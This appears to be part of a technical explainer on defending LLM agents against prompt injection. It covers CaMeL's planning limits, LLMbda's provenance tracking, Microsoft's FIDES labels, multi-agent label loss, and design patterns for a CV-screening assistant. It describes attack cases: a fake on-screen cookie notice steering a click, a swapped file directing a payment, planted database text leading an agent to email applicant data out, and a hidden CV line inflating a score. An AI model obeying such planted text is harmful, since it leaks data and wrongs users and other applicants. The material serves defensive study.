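CaMeL fails some tasks partly because the privileged model has to plan without access to what the tools return. Its plan is written before any tool runs and depends on the format of each result, so developers have to document every tool in detail. The model also can't change its approach when a tool returns something unexpected. On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners may reduce it.

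CaMeL also takes more computation. According to token counts from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the median AgentDojo task used about 1.8 times as many input tokens and 2.2 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. The averages rose more, by factors of about 3.6 and 6.1, because some tasks used far more tokens than others. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the extra running time makes such methods less practical for agents that must respond quickly.

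Planning ahead is hardest for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the next click usually depends on what has just appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program that covers situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

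An attacker could still mislead these agents by changing what appears on the screen. A fake cookie notice in an advertisement could trigger a branch that the planner wrote for real notices, leading the agent to click through to a malicious site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because "click at this point" has no fixed meaning, unlike "send this email".

### Keeping the labels correct

CaMeL depends on accurate records of where values came from, and Garby and colleagues found flaws in how it keeps them. For example, CaMeL updates a variable's record only when the program assigns the variable a new value. If a secret causes the program to skip an assignment, the variable stays marked as public, even though its value now reveals something about the secret.

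They therefore designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved with the proof checker Lean that its interpreter tracks these influences. An agent written in LLMbda and using GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks on, twice CaMeL's rate. Across three models, the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

The agent did better partly because its planner could endorse specific untrusted data, that is, approve it for use in a sensitive action before the agent had read it. Both successful attacks exploited such an approval. The user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The proof doesn't rule out this payment, because the plan had authorized it. When the planner couldn't endorse data, the agent blocked the attack but completed fewer tasks.

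Records can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details. One agent put the summary, including text that an attacker had planted in the database, into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it also emailed the details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data separately and having the interpreter keep tool output out of the instructions. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and zero with the fix.

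*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the boundary depends on software keeping source labels correct whenever it rebuilds a model's context.

### Information-flow tracking in products

Information-flow control software attaches labels to data and checks them before an action. In 2026, Microsoft began offering such a system, called FIDES, as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES gives each piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for how confidential it is. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted tool results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined model. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the main model can choose its actions one at a time.

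Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, and gives the rule for combining labels. A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people who could read every source may read it:

$$\mathrm{readers}(\text{result}) = \bigcap_i \mathrm{readers}(\text{source}_i)$$

If only the recruiter and Ben may read Ben's CV, and only the recruiter and Amina may read Amina's, then only the recruiter may read a text based on both. The software would stop the assistant from emailing Ben a comparison of the two applicants, whether an injection or a mistake caused the email.

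The rule becomes too strict when one model reads everything. A model mixes all the text in its context, so the software has to assume that each output depends on all of it. After the assistant has read 200 CVs, even a harmless invitation to Ben counts as text that only the recruiter may read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. CaMeL reduces the problem by giving each CV to the quarantined model in a separate call, so the answers about Ben carry only the label of Ben's CV.

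### Design patterns and what they give up

Many applications need less flexibility than CaMeL offers, and a simpler design may protect them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, each of which improves security by limiting what the application can do.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer didn't foresee, and any reasoning about results |
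| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Changing the plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns an answer in a restricted form, which the system then combines with the others | Anything that doesn't fit the form |
| Dual model | A privileged model handles untrusted text only through named placeholders | Direct reading of the text by the model that makes the decisions |
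| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps it can't work out beforehand |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that the reply should have reflected |

The patterns also differ in what they protect. Planning before reading untrusted text fixes which tools the agent calls, but that text can still change the content of an email the agent sends. Context minimization targets direct injection, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

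They suggest map-reduce for a CV-screening assistant, one of their case studies. A separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience and highest degree, and ordinary code ranks the results. Ben's hidden line can change his own fields but not Amina's. If the recruiter also wants a summary, a privileged model can write a sentence with blanks for the software to fill from the fields.

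### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide what each tool may do with each kind of data. To add a tool server to FIDES, Microsoft's labelling system, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from its inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy. FIDES treats data from a tool without labels as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes protection without warning. Treating such data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

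Operating systems offer only limited help with this. An Android app usually has a narrow purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can review them at installation. An agent's purpose, however, changes with each request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also describes a gap between the rules people state and the actions software can check. An employer might forbid sharing sensitive data, but the software receives only a request to send certain text to a certain address. Another language model could translate the rule into a formal policy, but nobody can yet guarantee that the translation is correct.

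### The corrupted score

Even a perfect policy leaves Ben some influence, because his CV is supposed to affect his score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious CV can still raise its own ranking under map-reduce, or make the quarantined model overstate the applicant's experience in a summary. They point out that a particularly good-looking CV could also raise an applicant's ranking. That comparison understates the problem, because a recruiter who opens the file can question Ben about a visible exaggeration but can't see the hidden line. And if there is only one job, Amina may lose it because Ben's score rose, even though hers didn't change.

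The employer could require a person to approve each invitation, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Microsoft says that frequent requests make users less vigilant. Information-flow control can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only when an action would break a policy. But Ben's invitation breaks no policy and would look ordinary even to an alert recruiter. Showing the CV passage that supports each field would help, because a claim of 20 years' experience with no visible source would stand out. However, the recruiter would have to check those passages for every applicant the assistant recommended, and would still miss any qualified applicant the assistant had ranked too low.
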